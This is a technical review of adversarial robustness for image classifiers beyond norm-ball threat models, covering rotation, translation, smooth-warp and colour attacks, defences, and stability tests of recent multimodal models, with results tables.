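# Robustness to image changes outside norm balls, and the mismatch between trained and faced threat models

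## Threat models and what a norm ball leaves out

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. A faint, carefully computed pattern added to a photograph is enough to fool most networks that have had no special training. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build classifiers that withstand such alterations and to find ways of measuring how well they do.

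Most of this research assumes an adversary who can change every pixel, but only within a small limit on the change to each pixel or to all of them together. Images also change when a camera tilts, evening light turns a scene yellow, or an object stands slightly further to the left. These changes leave the subject recognisable but change many pixel values substantially, so a classifier that resists faint noise may have no protection against them.

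The choice of which alterations to consider has a name. A threat model is a rule N that assigns to each input x the set N(x) of altered inputs an adversary may submit. (Some authors call N(x) the perturbation set.) Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, require only that N(x) contain x itself, so the same definition covers noise, rotation and recolouring. For a classifier f, they define the expected adversarial risk as

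L_N(f) = E_(x, y) [ max_(x′ ∈ N(x)) loss(f(x′), y) ],

the average, over images x with true labels y, of the worst loss the adversary can cause. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the share of images for which N(x) contains at least one input that f gets wrong. Ordinary test error is the special case in which N(x) contains only x.

The usual choice of N is a norm ball around the original image x, which is the set of images whose difference from x has a norm of at most some radius. Each image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel and colour channel, and the difference is the altered image minus x. The l_1 norm of the difference is the sum of the absolute changes, the l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change. Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of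 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, sets the CIFAR-10 radius at 8/255 (about 0.031) for l_∞ and 0.5 for l_2. It has no l_1 ranking, but *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) uses an l_1 radius of 12.

### Training and testing inside a ball

Adversarial training fits a network to the worst altered version of each example that an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem: choose the network's parameters to minimise the adversarial risk, where each evaluation of that risk itself requires a maximisation over N(x). For the inner maximisation they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a point in the ball and computes the gradient of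 the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the l_∞ case it then moves every pixel by a fixed step α according to the sign of the gradient:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(gradient) ).

The projection Π moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. After some number of rounds, the training procedure updates the network on the resulting image as if it were an ordinary example.

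The same attack is used for testing. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation a given attack finds. Computing the true figure for a norm ball is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound, and a weak attack overstates the network's robustness.

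PGD can be weak in this sense. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss rounds to zero when the network is very confident, so a network can look robust merely because its outputs are large. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that queries the network without using gradients. They tested more than 50 published classifiers with it. In all cases but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

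When a model faces several threat models, robust accuracy under one of them is not enough. Union accuracy is the share of test images on which the model withstands every attack in a stated list. It cannot be calculated from the accuracy under each attack alone. A model that resists noise on 70% of images and rotation on 70% may have a union accuracy anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compare union accuracy with the average over attacks and consider the union the more natural measure for security, since a real adversary picks whichever change works. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also recommends union accuracy, because it provides a single number for comparing all training methods.

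### Why norm balls became the standard

A norm ball has two parameters, p and the radius. Projecting onto it takes very little compute, at least for the two most common norms, l_∞ and l_2. The l_∞ projection clips each pixel's change to the radius, and the l_2 projection scales the whole change down to the radius if it is longer. This saving matters a lot because PGD projects at every step, and adversarial training runs PGD on every batch of images.

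Fixed radii also make results comparable across papers. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogues 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard, 98 of them for the CIFAR-10 l_∞ ball. The most robust of those 98 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

None of this required the ball to match what people see, and its users have mostly known that. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity", and values it for making the adversary's power explicit and reproducible. Mądry and colleagues had already named broader notions of similarity as an important direction for later work. Goodfellow's lecture slides, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), give a practical argument for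 l_∞. In an example with handwritten digits, some digits of different classes are closer in l_2 than a digit and a noisy copy of itself, while a bound on l_∞ still allows changes that are large in the other norms.

Habit also explains much of the use of pixel norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

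### What one pixel of movement costs

Suppose the left half of a 32×32 greyscale image is black (0) and the right half is white (1), and the edge between them moves one pixel to the right. This changes only one pixel in each of the 32 rows, from white to black. A person would see the same picture, but the l_∞ distance between the two images is 1, about 32 times the usual l_∞ radius, and the l_2 distance is √32, or about 5.7, more than 11 times the usual l_2 radius.

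Brightening every pixel by 0.03 in a grey image with no value above 0.97 gives an l_∞ distance of 0.03, just inside the ball. But all 1,024 pixels have changed, so the l_2 distance is √(1,024 × 0.03²) = 0.96, almost twice the permitted 0.5. The l_2 ball therefore excludes a uniform brightening that the l_∞ ball allows and few people would notice. The reverse also happens, since the l_2 ball lets an adversary change a single pixel by 0.5, sixteen times the l_∞ limit. The l_1 distances of the two edits are nearly the same, at 32 for the shifted edge and 30.7 for the brightening.

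Photographs behave like the toy image. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 pictures that a slight rotation and shift had turned into adversarial examples. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the largest change was at least 0.87, and the l_2 distance from the original was at least 15.83.

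Including the shifted edge in the threat model requires a set of a different shape, because an l_∞ ball wide enough to contain the edge has radius 1 and so contains every possible image. Even at radius 0.5, the adversary can replace any image with a uniform mid-grey, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

### Whether small distances look small to people

A norm ball may fail as a model of perception by excluding images that look the same, as with the shifted edge, or by including images that look different. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point to the first failure but grant that images close enough in some l_p norm do look alike. Sharif and colleagues tested that claim with 399 online participants.

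They ran one study per norm. In each, separate groups of people saw original images, images altered to fool a network but not people, or images altered by a similar amount but meant to fool people too. Each participant labelled 25 images using ten classes. For the third norm, l_0, which counts the pixels that differ, a team member made the digits meant to fool people by hand in a photo editor. For the other two norms, an algorithm raised or lowered the structural similarity to the original while keeping the norm fixed or bounded.

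| Norm and images | Size of change | Accuracy on originals | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4.5–4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At one and the same distance, then, people may see the original object or something else, depending on where the change falls. That is good evidence that the norm does not track perceived similarity at the sizes tested. It says much less about today's benchmarks. An l_2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and 0.1 is about three times 8/255; Sharif and colleagues themselves allow that people might not be fooled at lower thresholds. (Some changes inside a norm ball do alter the true label, which is a separate problem for whoever sets the radius.)

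Sen and colleagues removed the dependence on a radius by having people increase a change step by step until it became just noticeable. They kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. On a photograph of a cat, altering 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at a median strength of 62 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 37 when the 288 values were around the cat's eyes. Two changes that alter equally many values with equal strength have the same length in every p-norm, so no choice of p can account for the difference. The experiment used only three photographs, but a single clear counterexample refutes a claim about all images. Of the distances they tried, l_3 came closest to human judgement, though with considerable scatter.

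### How the trained and the faced threat model can differ

Dai and colleagues use "source" for the threat model a defender trains against and "target" for the one the deployed system faces. A threat-model mismatch is any difference between the two. Mismatches come in three forms, which need different remedies.

The mildest mismatch is the same norm with a larger radius, as when a defender trains at 8/255 and the adversary uses 16/255. The target threat model then contains the source, so the risk on the target is at least as high as on the source. Dai and colleagues reserve the term "unforeseen" for targets that strictly contain the source. They bound the increase in risk in terms of how far the network's internal features can move, which they call variation. Most other papers use "unforeseen attack" more loosely, for any attack that the defender did not use in training or tuning.

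A different kind of change is harder to reason about. The l_∞ ball and the set of small rotations of an image overlap very little, and neither contains the other, so low risk on one implies nothing about risk on the other. This problem can arise even between two norms. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) deals with classifiers that resist attacks in one l_p norm but have no robustness in another, although on CIFAR-10 three more passes through the training data were enough to fix this. An evaluator can make such cases fit the stricter definition by including both the source and the new kind of change in the target, which amounts to reporting union accuracy.

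Finally, an adversary may combine two kinds of change, for example by rotating an image slightly and then adding faint noise. The result can lie outside both sets, so even perfect union accuracy guarantees nothing about it. Tramèr and Boneh studied an adversary who uses a fraction of one budget and the remaining fraction of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two types of l_p noise this way does no more damage than the better of the two alone. They proved that, for linear classifiers in a simple statistical model, mixing l_∞ noise with rotations and translations does more damage than either alone, and they observed the same in networks trained on real images. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the damage from these two kinds of change accumulates.

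*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) takes the view that no single, simply defined kind of change is likely to capture the image changes a deployed model encounters. This judgement is about conditions outside the benchmarks, and the shifted-edge example alone makes it hard to dispute.

### Random and worst-case change

Two evaluators who agree on N(x) can still report very different accuracies if one draws an altered image from the set at random and the other searches for the worst one. Suppose that a tenth of the permitted rotations of a photograph fool a classifier. A random test will count the photograph as correct nine times out of ten, while a worst-case test will count it as a failure. An intermediate test, which Engstrom and colleagues call worst-of-k, draws k random changes and keeps the most damaging one. With k = 10, it would find a rotation that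 fools the classifier about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Engstrom and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 3 pixels. The network kept reasonable accuracy when the rotations and shifts were random, but exhaustively searching a grid of angles and shifts for the worst combination cut its accuracy from 93% to 3%.

Whether average or worst-case accuracy matters more depends on who or what causes the change. RobustBench scores blur, fog and similar "common corruptions" by average accuracy over types and severities, because no attacker chooses them. The average suits a developer who worries about badly mounted cameras. Someone who can pick the angle, or try several, can give the classifier an image much nearer the worst case without access to its internals.

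## Rotations, translations and smooth warps

A rotation combined with a translation (a shift of the whole picture) has three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the origin at the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu,

v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv.

The new coordinates are rarely whole numbers. For example, a pixel ten columns to the right of the centre, rotated by 30 degrees and shifted by three columns, lands at (11.66, 5). To produce an image on the usual grid, the software starts from each output pixel and finds the point in the original that maps to it. It then blends the four pixels around that point using bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel the weight (1 − its horizontal distance from the point) × (1 − its vertical distance). A point that lies on a row of pixels, three tenths of the way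 from column 11 to column 12, therefore takes 70% of its value from column 11 and 30% from column 12. Output pixels that map to points outside the original are usually filled with black.

The threat model N(x) contains every image that some permitted combination of the three numbers can produce. An adversary chooses only these three values, compared with 3,072 when adding noise to a CIFAR-10 picture.

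### How far accuracy falls

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 24 pixels on ImageNet (photographs, used at 299×299). They compared four ways of choosing the rotation and shift: the single random draw, the worst-of-k test with k = 10, a gradient search and a grid search. The gradient search runs 200 steps of PGD on the angle and the two shifts instead of on the pixels, which works because bilinear interpolation is differentiable. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts.

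| Accuracy of a standard network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts do. On CIFAR-10, a grid of rotations alone reduced accuracy to 24.7%, while a grid of shifts alone reduced it to 66.2%. Part of the resistance to shifts comes from the random cropping of images in standard training. When the ImageNet network was trained without random crops, its accuracy under the full grid of rotations and shifts fell from 31.4% to 16.5%.

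Rotation cuts off an image's corners and may remove part of the object, but this missing content does not explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and training networks on the padded images. Grid accuracy was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet figure is lower than without the canvas.

Training against l_∞ noise gives no dependable protection. On MNIST it did harm: the l_∞-trained network fell to 1.2% under the grid, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. The difference came from shifts. Under shifts alone the l_∞-trained network kept 34% and the standard one 90%, while under rotations alone they were about equal, at 72% and 71%. On CIFAR-10 the l_∞-trained network actually did slightly better than the standard one (6.0% against 2.8%), despite starting from a lower accuracy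 on unaltered images. Both figures are so close to zero that the CIFAR-10 result is best read as a failure to transfer, without evidence of harm. (Tramèr and Boneh proved that the two kinds of robustness can conflict in a simple statistical model.)

### Why gradient search fails

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single randomly chosen rotation and shift. Gradient attacks are the standard tool inside a norm ball, where the peaks that PGD reaches from different starting points tend to have similar loss, so it matters little which one it climbs. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. With only three dimensions to search, an attack that reaches a low peak has few ways to leave it. The angles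 that cause errors also do not form one continuous range, so a network may misclassify a photograph at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again.

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with gradients alone would give 63% robust accuracy, but the grid search gives 3%. Gradient attacks also overestimate the robustness of networks with spatial training. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotations and shifts found by a gradient search. Its accuracy was 89.9% under the same kind of search but 69.7% under the grid search.

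Three dimensions are few enough to search with a grid. The search requires 775 runs of the network per image and no access to its internals, so an outsider who can submit pictures can carry it out. A finer grid finds slightly more failures. When Yang and colleagues repeated some tests with 7,500 combinations, the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network dropped from 70.4% to 68.3%. Only a proof that covers the whole range can rule out failures between grid points.

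### Smooth warps

StAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced, gives every pixel its own displacement. Output pixel i, at position (u_i, v_i), takes the colour that the original has at (u_i + Δu_i, v_i + Δv_i), again with bilinear interpolation. For a 32×32 picture the attacker thus chooses 2,048 numbers. Without some restraint they could scramble the image completely, so the attack looks for the displacement field f that minimises

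L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f).

The first term is the lead of the strongest other class over the class the attacker wants, and it falls to zero once the wanted class is ahead. The second term is the smoothness penalty, which adds up, over all pixels p and their immediate neighbours q,

√[ (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ].

The constant τ, 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the balance between the two. Because the penalty measures only how differently neighbouring pixels move, shifting the whole picture five pixels to the left adds nothing to it, while pulling two adjacent pixels apart adds a lot. The resulting warp bends the image gently, most strongly around the edges of the object.

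StAdv succeeded in at least 98.8% of cases against undefended networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues also tested it on networks trained on PGD attacks within an l_∞ ball, where it succeeded in 28–50% of cases on MNIST and in 32% and 49% on two CIFAR-10 networks. A strong noise attack, held to the limits used in training, succeeded in 1–3% of cases on MNIST and in 14% and 21% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the noise attack, which had a fixed limit, while the warp was constrained only by a penalty. It still shows that networks trained inside the ball remain considerably vulnerable to warps.

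Xiao and colleagues tested whether people notice the warps. They showed 93 online participants an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. These warps only had to fool an ordinary ImageNet network. Fooling a PGD-trained network may take a stronger warp, and the study does not show whether people would notice one.

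The original StAdv does not define a set N(x), because it favors smooth displacements without limiting their size. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the penalty with a cap on the displacement, which makes it a threat model in the usual sense. They then combined the warp with a six-parameter transformation of the whole image that covers rotation, shift, scaling and shear, and followed the gradient in all parameters at once. Their plots show a much smoother loss surface than the one Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation and shift, plausibly because a search that gets stuck in angle can still make progress in thousands of other directions. That helps an attacker who may also warp the image, but an evaluator who wants to find the worst pure rotation still needs the grid.

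### Training on transformed images

The simplest defence is augmentation, which rotates and shifts each training image at random. A stronger one is worst-of-10 training, in which the network learns from whichever of ten randomly altered copies of an image gives the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues found that this made training about six times slower. They also tried voting at test time, where the system classifies several copies of the input image, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the most common answer.

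Yang and colleagues added an invariance penalty to the training loss. If x′ is an altered version of x, the network minimises

loss(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)),

where D measures how far apart the two outputs are. The best results came from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty asks for the same output on both versions whether or not that output is correct. In the table, the results up to and including the vote come from Engstrom and colleagues and the others from Yang and colleagues, whose networks and training schedules differed somewhat.

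| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 91.3% | 69.2% |
| Worst-of-10 training over a wider range (40 degrees), with vote | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Random augmentation with invariance penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst-of-10 training with invariance penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Gradient search in training with invariance penalty | 90.0% | 78.9% |

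The penalty takes little compute for the robustness it adds. Random augmentation with the penalty beat worst-of-10 training without it, which scored 71.2% in Yang and colleagues' own runs. They chose λ by grid accuracy on the test set, which inflates the figures slightly, although a wide range of values worked. Oddly, gradient search was the best way they found to train a network, even though it is poor at testing one.

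On ImageNet, which was harder, random augmentation raised grid accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points. Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy to 52.8% without that loss, and adding the vote raised it to 56.5%. The vote works well only if the network is already robust to rotations. With a standard CIFAR-10 network, it raised grid accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

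These defences can depend on details that are easily left out of the threat model, such as how the gaps left by rotating an image are filled. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotated images with black filler, and its accuracy was 59.9% under a grid attack that also used black. When the attack instead filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge, accuracy fell to 40.6%. The permitted angles and shifts were the same throughout, so the mismatch in filler alone caused the 19.3-point drop. Alternating between the two fillers in training gave 57.0% accuracy against black filler and 52.6% against mirrored filler.

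Yang and colleagues proved that, in one idealised setting, spatial robustness does not require giving up ordinary accuracy. In that setting, every image belongs to exactly one family of slightly rotated and shifted versions, and all versions in a family have the same label. A classifier can then give one answer for the whole family without losing accuracy on ordinary images, so the most robust classifier is also the most accurate. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any such classifier. In practice, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised ordinary accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that are often tilted to begin with, but lowered it from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10.

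### Building rotation into the network

A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating the input rotates its internal feature maps in the same way. Designers achieve this by constraining the filters, for example by applying each one in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. That design guarantees equivariance only for multiples of 90 degrees, so the guarantee does not cover the rotations available to an attacker limited to 30 degrees.

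This is probably why equivariance alone helps so little against a grid search. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an equivariant network with ordinary training kept 16.9% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for their standard network. Training on randomly rotated images raised accuracy to 71.6% for the equivariant network and 58.3% for a plain one. A plain network trained with both augmentation and the invariance penalty did slightly better than either.

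*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found that, on CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10 degrees fooled a plain network 77.9% of the time on average and a rotation-equivariant network 52.1% of the time. The absolute rates are hard to reconcile with other work. Shifts of up to 3 pixels fooled the plain network 88.8% of the time, while Engstrom and colleagues' network trained without random crops classified 82% of randomly shifted images correctly. The comparison between the two designs is therefore more trustworthy than either number. The equivariant design barely helped against StAdv, lowering the attack's success rate from 83.4% to 83.1%, and noise attacks fooled the equivariant networks almost every time.

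Yang and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate an image's rotation and shift, then undid them before classification. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43–45%, because transforming the image twice left wide empty borders. It rose to 83–84% when they subtracted the estimate from the attacker's parameters and transformed the original image once. A defender could not obtain the higher accuracy this way in deployment, because the system would not know the attacker's parameters.

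### Current models

The networks in these experiments were small and trained on modest collections of images. Training on far more images, with objects at every position and angle, has only partly solved the problem.

DINOv2 is a widely used image network that learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that its output can still change drastically when the image moves by a few pixels. They distinguish cyclic shifts, in which the columns that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other, from realistic shifts, in which a camera turns slightly and new columns replace the ones that leave. A network can be designed to be exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, but one such network could fail after a realistic shift of one pixel.

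*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on labelling each region of a photograph, scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. A cyclic shift barely changed the average score, from 0.762 on upright images to 0.760. A quarter turn lowered it to 0.456, even though the test rotated the features back before reading them.

Tests of multimodal models, which answer questions about a picture in words, have been milder. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested eight cyclic shifts of each image, by 4 to 16 pixels, and rotations of 30 degrees left and right, and counted how often the answer changed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with different questions on newer models, including Qwen3-VL-2B.

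| Share of answers that change | One shift | Any of 8 shifts | One rotation | Either of 2 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% | 17% | 12% | 17% |

The failures are concentrated in certain images. If each shift had an independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, eight shifts would change it for about half the images, but they changed it for only 19%. Models also tend to make more mistakes on the unstable images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of questions correctly overall, and 88% of those where no visual change altered its answer. A few extra queries on shifted copies of an image can therefore help users judge whether to trust an answer.

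A changed answer can still be correct, because some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on the picture's orientation. But Rosenfeld and colleagues found that rotation also changed many answers that should not depend on it. Wani and colleagues found that, across 6,986 rotated images, 390 of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers went from right to wrong and 262 from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 59.8%. Shifts lowered it to 61.4%. With two rotated copies per image, the same counts put accuracy under the worse rotation for each image somewhere between 50% and 60%, depending on how often the model got both copies wrong.

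That is an improvement on Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network, which lost eight points to a single random rotation and three to a random shift, though the tasks differ and a 16-pixel shift is small on a large photograph. It is much less clear how far worst-case robustness has improved. Testing two angles is a weak search compared with testing 31 angles and 25 shifts, and neither group tried smooth warps. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also several generations old. Making models larger does not seem to solve the problem. Wani and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision families were more accurate but no more stable, although their combined measure also includes misleading text pasted onto the image.

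Fine-tuning on rotated images may help more. The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning fully corrected Gemma-3's unstable descriptions of rotated pictures. The evidence is four qualitative labels, which give little information about robustness at the worst angle.

Tests that ask a model to recognise a rotation measure spatial reasoning rather than robustness to rotation. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably tell a picture turned by 90 degrees from one turned by 270, which people do with over 97% accuracy. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of pairs of printed letters in which one was a rotated copy of the other. A classifier that was perfectly invariant to rotation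 would also fail RotBench, since its output would be identical for all four orientations.

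## Colour shifts

Recolouring a picture changes its pixel values but leaves every edge in place, so it is closer to norm-bounded noise than a rotation is. Networks trained on noise resist it better, by an amount that depends on how far the colours move.

### Turning the colour wheel

The simplest colour attack describes each pixel by its hue (a position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, added one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation:

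h′ = (h + δ_h) mod 1,  s′ = clip(s + δ_s, 0, 1),  v′ = v.

The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of a hue shift δ_h and a saturation shift δ_s, and stops at the first pair that makes the network misclassify the image. It draws δ_h from the whole colour wheel, where a value of 1 is a full turn. It draws δ_s from a range that starts at zero and widens with each trial, because very washed-out or garish pictures look unnatural. The argument that the resulting images are adversarial examples relies on a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour.

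The attack cut a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift fooled the network on just over 14% of images, so random and worst-case tests differ as sharply here as they do for rotations. Training inside the l_∞ ball barely helped, as the attack cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 87.3% to 8.4%. A network trained on randomly shifted copies had 69.1% accuracy under attack and 89.9% on unaltered images.

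Turning the hue can take an image far outside the usual l_∞ ball of radius 8/255. A third of a turn passes each channel's level on to the next, so a sky-blue pixel with red, green and blue levels of (0.4, 0.6, 0.9) becomes pink, with levels of (0.9, 0.4, 0.6). Red changes by 0.5, about 16 times the radius. For small turns, one channel at a time moves by 6 · δ_h · d, where d is the gap between the pixel's largest and smallest levels. The sky-blue pixel has d = 0.5, so it leaves the ball after a turn of just under 4 degrees. Grey pixels have d = 0 and never change. A half turn changes a pixel's largest channel by d, so it takes a picture out of the ball if any pixel has d above 8/255, as at least one does in almost any colour photograph.

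### One function for every colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, generalised the hue shift. In their functional threat model, the adversary chooses a single function f and applies it to every pixel colour:

(x_1, …, x_n) → (f(x_1), …, f(x_n)).

A uniform colour change gives all pixels of the same colour the same new colour. The hue and saturation shift is a special case, and so is a wrong white balance, where a camera tints the whole picture by multiplying red, green and blue by badly chosen factors. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that a uniform change can be larger than noise before anyone notices, because it preserves outlines and shading.

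ReColorAdv is their attack of this kind. It places a grid of points in colour space and stores a new colour at each one. A colour that falls between grid points gets a weighted average of the new colours at the eight surrounding corners (trilinear interpolation). The attack adjusts the stored colours by gradient descent, under two restraints:

- No stored colour may move more than a fixed amount along any axis. The attack clips larger moves.
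- Neighbouring grid points should move in similar ways. The attack adds a penalty to its loss, λ · Σ ‖(f(g_j) − g_j) − (f(g_k) − g_k)‖_2, summed over neighbouring grid points g_j and g_k, with λ = 0.05.

Like the original StAdv, ReColorAdv encourages smoothness without enforcing it, but it does enforce its cap on how far each colour can move. Smoothness matters because the rule that equal colours stay equal would restrain the attack rather little if similar colours could move in unrelated directions. The main version has 16 × 32 × 32 grid points, while a CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels, many with a colour of their own.

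The choice of colour space also affects how visible the change is. Equal distances in RGB can look very unequal, and RGB mixes brightness with colour. CIELUV has one axis for lightness (L) and two for colour (U and V), and straight-line distance in it roughly matches perceived difference. In one of Laidlaw and Feizi's examples, the RGB attack left bright green patches, while the CIELUV attack gave a plausible picture. They made the grid coarser along L because a fine one sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

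In RGB, they capped the change at 0.1 per channel, about 25/255 or three times the usual l_∞ radius. In CIELUV, they capped it at 0.06 on axes rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By their own rescaling formula, that is 6 units of L and 12 of U and V, but their text gives 3 for U and V, so anyone reproducing the attack should check the code.

They also proved that recolouring and noise together reach images that neither reaches alone. Suppose the adversary may multiply a greyscale image by any factor between 1 − ε_2 and 1 + ε_2, then change each pixel by up to ε_1, where ε_1 < ε_2. If the adversary darkens the whole image by the full factor and then brightens one pixel by ε_1, any other pixel that started above ε_1/ε_2 has moved by more than ε_1. The image is therefore outside the l_∞ ball, and no single factor could produce both the brightened pixel and the rest. With ε_1 = 8/255 and ε_2 = 0.1,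 a pixel that starts at 0.32 is bright enough. A brightness change alone also leaves the ball if any pixel starts above ε_1/ε_2. For example, a 10% change moves a pixel at 0.8 by 0.08, which is more than 8/255 (about 0.03).

### Results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked networks trained in different ways. The noise attack used the usual l_∞ radius. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training designed for the norm ball. The attack in the last column jointly optimises noise, a warp and a CIELUV recolouring of the same image.

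| Trained against | Unaltered | ReColorAdv, RGB | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | l_∞ noise | StAdv | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| l_∞ noise | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| StAdv | 82.7% | 16.9% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| All three combined | 88.9% | 30.6% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
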